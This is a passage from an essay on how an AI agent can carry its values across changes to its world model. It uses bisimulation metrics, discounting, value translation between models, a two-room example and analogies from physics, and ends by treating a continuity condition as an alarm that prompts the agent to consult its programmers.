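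Ferns and colleagues proved that the values of two states, meaning the most an agent can expect to collect from each, never differ by more than the distance between the states. The proof works backwards from the end of a plan. If no two later states differ in value by more than their distance, then moving probability from one to another changes the expected value by at most the probability moved times the distance it moves. The jetties' values, 4.50 and 4.59, differ by exactly the distance between them. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended the method to continuous models, which de Blanc's procedure didn't cover.

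An agent that changes its world model has to compare states of two models. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) generalised the distance to this case, even if the models have different numbers of states and different actions. Suppose an agent matches each new state with an old one, matches the actions as well as possible, and keeps using the plan that was best in its old model. It then loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the greatest distance between any new state and its match. If γ = 0.9 and no new state is more than 0.01 from its match, the agent loses at most 0.2, when the most it could collect is 10.

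This result is the closest thing to a proven version of the continuity condition, but it assumes that both models already have rewards. An agent with a new world model has no rewards for the new states until it translates its values. If it copies each new state's reward from its match, the rewards agree by construction, and the distance measures only differences in how states lead to one another. In the two-room world, matching each room to itself and swapping the rooms both preserve the moves exactly, so both have a distance of zero. Bisimulation metrics can therefore show that an agent's old plans will still work under a given translation of its values, but not that the translation is right.

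### Goals about the distant future

These bounds depend partly on the discount factor. Suppose the caretaker's goal is for the dam at the outlet never to break. In its old model the dam is unbreakable, and in its new one the dam has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking each year. Such a dam is certain to break eventually, so the caretaker's score falls from 1 to 0, as it would even if the chance were one in a billion.

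*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with coins. Under a standard distance without discounting, a coin that always lands heads is at distance 0 from an identical coin, but at distance 1 from a coin with any chance of landing tails. A fair coin and a very slightly biased one are also at distance 1. If heads and tails move a counter in opposite directions, the fair coin's counter swings back and forth without limit, while the biased coin's counter eventually drifts off in one direction for good.

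Discounting removes the jump. If the caretaker cares 1 percent less about each successive year, the one in 10,000 chance lowers its score by only about 0.01. But programmers who want a lake to last may not want an agent that cares 63 percent less about what happens a century from now.

The programmers could instead look for the cases where a jump is possible. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for finding them. In its example, a state s is 0.05 away from both t and u. If the probabilities in the model are slightly wrong, the distance from s to t stays near 0.05, but the distance from s to u jumps to 1. The algorithm applies to models without actions, so the programmers would have to fix the agent's plan before using it. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves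 that distances can also limit differences in value for agents that don't discount, but such a limit is of little use where the distance can jump.

### A hundred small steps

A hundred updates that each change a score by only 0.01 can take it from 0 to 1. If the changes are as likely to go up as down, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. They won't cancel if something pushes them in the same direction, such as always resolving unclear cases by counting more animals as fish.

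Whether the continuity condition prevents this depends on how the agent applies it. If the agent uses a single rule to assign a utility function to each possible model, the condition applies directly to the first and last models, so the agent's scores can have moved by at most L times the distance between those two, regardless of the models in between. But if the agent translates its values from each model to the next, the total change in its scores is limited only by the sum of the limits for each step. If the agent changes its mind back and forth, that sum can grow without bound while the model stays close to where it started.

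To keep the total change in a score below 0.1, the programmers of such an agent could allow a change of 0.05 in the first update, 0.025 in the second, and half the previous limit in each one after that. The tenth update could then change a score by no more than about 0.0001. This protects the original values but leaves the agent unable to correct a mistake that it discovers late.

### Translating step by step or from the start

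An agent on its tenth world model can either translate its values from the ninth model or go back to the utility function its programmers wrote for the first, and each method tends to fail in its own way.

Translating step by step loses information, as with De Blanc's maps between corridors of four and five cells. Suppose the agent wants to stand in the second of four cells, so it scores that cell 1 and the others 0. If it adopts the five-cell model and then returns to the four-cell one, translating its values each time, the second cell scores about 0.85 and the third about 0.14. After five such round trips, the scores are about 0.57 and 0.40. The agent still prefers the second cell, but it would give up much less to be there. It could have avoided this loss by going back to its original utility function.

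Translating from the start ignores everything the agent has learned about which state is which. In the two-room world, de Blanc's method swapped the rooms because their estimated brightness levels had swapped. Suppose the agent also has a thermometer. Let the chance of a bright reading be 0.5 + a in the first room and 0.5 − a in the second, and let the chance of a warm reading be 0.5 + b in the first and 0.5 − b in the second. At first a is 0.01 and b is 0, so the first room is brighter and the two are equally warm.

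The estimates then change slowly, moving the point (a, b) halfway round a circle in 180 one-degree steps. It passes through (0, 0.01), where the first room is warmer, and ends at (−0.01, 0), where the first room is darker. At every step, exchanging the rooms fits the readings about 13,000 times worse than keeping them, so an agent that translates step by step keeps the first room throughout. But if the agent compares the last model directly with the first, exchanging the rooms fits perfectly, so it moves to the second room.

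Without the thermometer, the estimates from the light sensor alone have to pass through a tie, where even a chain of best matches would exchange the rooms. The continuity condition would prevent this if the distance between models depended on which room was which, because exchanging the rooms changes their scores by 1 while the model hardly changes.

The step-by-step translation is right if the programmers wanted the agent near their equipment, and the direct one is right if they wanted it in the brighter room. An agent could compute both and ask the programmers if the results differ.

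### Returning to the same model with different values

The rooms follow the same pattern as square roots. Every complex number except zero has two square roots, which lie on opposite sides of zero in the plane. Taking a square root halves a number's angle, so when a number moves round a circle centred on zero, each root turns through half the angle. If the number starts at 1, one of its roots is also 1. When the number has gone round once and is back at 1, that root has gone only half-way round and is at −1. The two roots have swapped places, though both moved continuously. After the number goes round a second time, each root is back where it started.

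The point (a, b) for one room and the opposite point for the other are like a pair of square roots. A model that ignores labels records that there are two such rooms but not which is which, so after half a turn it is the same model as before. The agent followed its values continuously, but it returns to that model preferring the darker room instead of the brighter one. Smaller steps don't prevent this, and neither does a smaller L, as long as L is large enough for the agent to follow the room at all.

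No continuous rule that uses only the current model and ignores labels can avoid this. After half a turn the rooms have swapped roles, so the first room's score minus the second's must have changed sign. Since this difference changes continuously, it must pass through zero, where the rule scores the two rooms equally. A rule that scores brightness, for example, does so when the rooms are equally bright. An agent that always strongly prefers one room must therefore switch its preference abruptly at some point or rely on its history.

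No one seems to have observed an exchange like this in a learned world model, but a milder effect has been measured in neural networks. In *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) changed an image in 12 small steps, the last of which returned it to the original. At each step they found the rotation that best aligned the network's internal activity around the two neighbouring images. Combining the rotations round the loop often left a net rotation, even in networks that were nearly identical by a standard measure of similarity.

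Their loops changed the input but not the network, so the result is little evidence of what would happen to values when a model changes. The net rotation also shrinks to zero as the loop gets smaller, unlike the exchange of square roots, which is complete on any circle around zero, however small. But the experiment does show that many good local alignments can add up to a mismatch, detectable only by going all the way around the loop and comparing the end with the beginning.

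### Theories that don't join up smoothly

An agent cannot always move smoothly from one theory to another. Newtonian gravity is supposed to be what remains of general relativity when the speed of light goes to infinity. In relativity, a single structure determines both times and distances, but in the limit it splits into two, one for times and one for distances. The philosopher Samuel Fletcher has shown that whether relativity approaches Newtonian gravity depends on which quantities the two theories are required to agree on. The programmers of an agent that switched physical theories would face the same choice, and would presumably pick the quantities the agent valued.

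Light offers a simpler example. When two beams of brightness 1 overlap, a theory of rays adds their brightness and predicts 2 everywhere. A theory of waves predicts stripes, with brightness varying between 0 and 4. As the wavelength gets shorter, the stripes get narrower but no fainter, so the wave theory's prediction at any one point does not converge to 2. Its average over a patch does converge to 2, and is within 0.007 of 2 when the patch is 100 stripes wide.

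An agent that valued the average light on a lake could switch between the two theories with hardly any change in its scores. If it valued the light on a speck of algae, its scores under the two theories would differ widely at any wavelength, and it could double its score by moving the speck onto a bright stripe. Quantum physics approaches classical physics in a similar way, with oscillations that get faster and faster and disappear only when averaged. This helps de Blanc's agent, because the temperature of a region is an average over an enormous number of particles. An agent that valued the path of one particular atom would have more trouble switching theories.

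The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that limits between physical theories are typically uneven in this way. If so, the programmers can't expect one value of L to work for everything an agent might care about, because the same two theories can be close for one goal and far apart for another.

### Changes that ought to be abrupt

A strict continuity condition could also stop an agent from changing its values when it should. Sometimes a short report rightly overturns a whole way of thinking, as when the brain researchers read about a decisive experiment. The condition allows this if the distance between models reflects how much they conflict rather than how long the report was.

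Instructions are a harder case. Suppose the caretaker has wrongly excluded lungfish, and its programmers tell it to count them. The lake's score rises from 340 to 360, but the caretaker's expectations about what will happen in the lake stay the same. If the distance between models depends only on such expectations, the distance is zero, so the condition rules out the correction. The programmers would have to exempt their own instructions, and the agent would then need to tell instructions from information, even though a message saying that lungfish are fish could be either.

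It may be better to use the condition as an alarm than as a prohibition. An agent that found its scores changing by more than L allowed could keep its old utility function and ask its programmers about the outcomes whose scores had changed the most. In the two-room world, the agent would have asked before it left the room containing the programmers' equipment, and the caretaker would have asked about the frogs.
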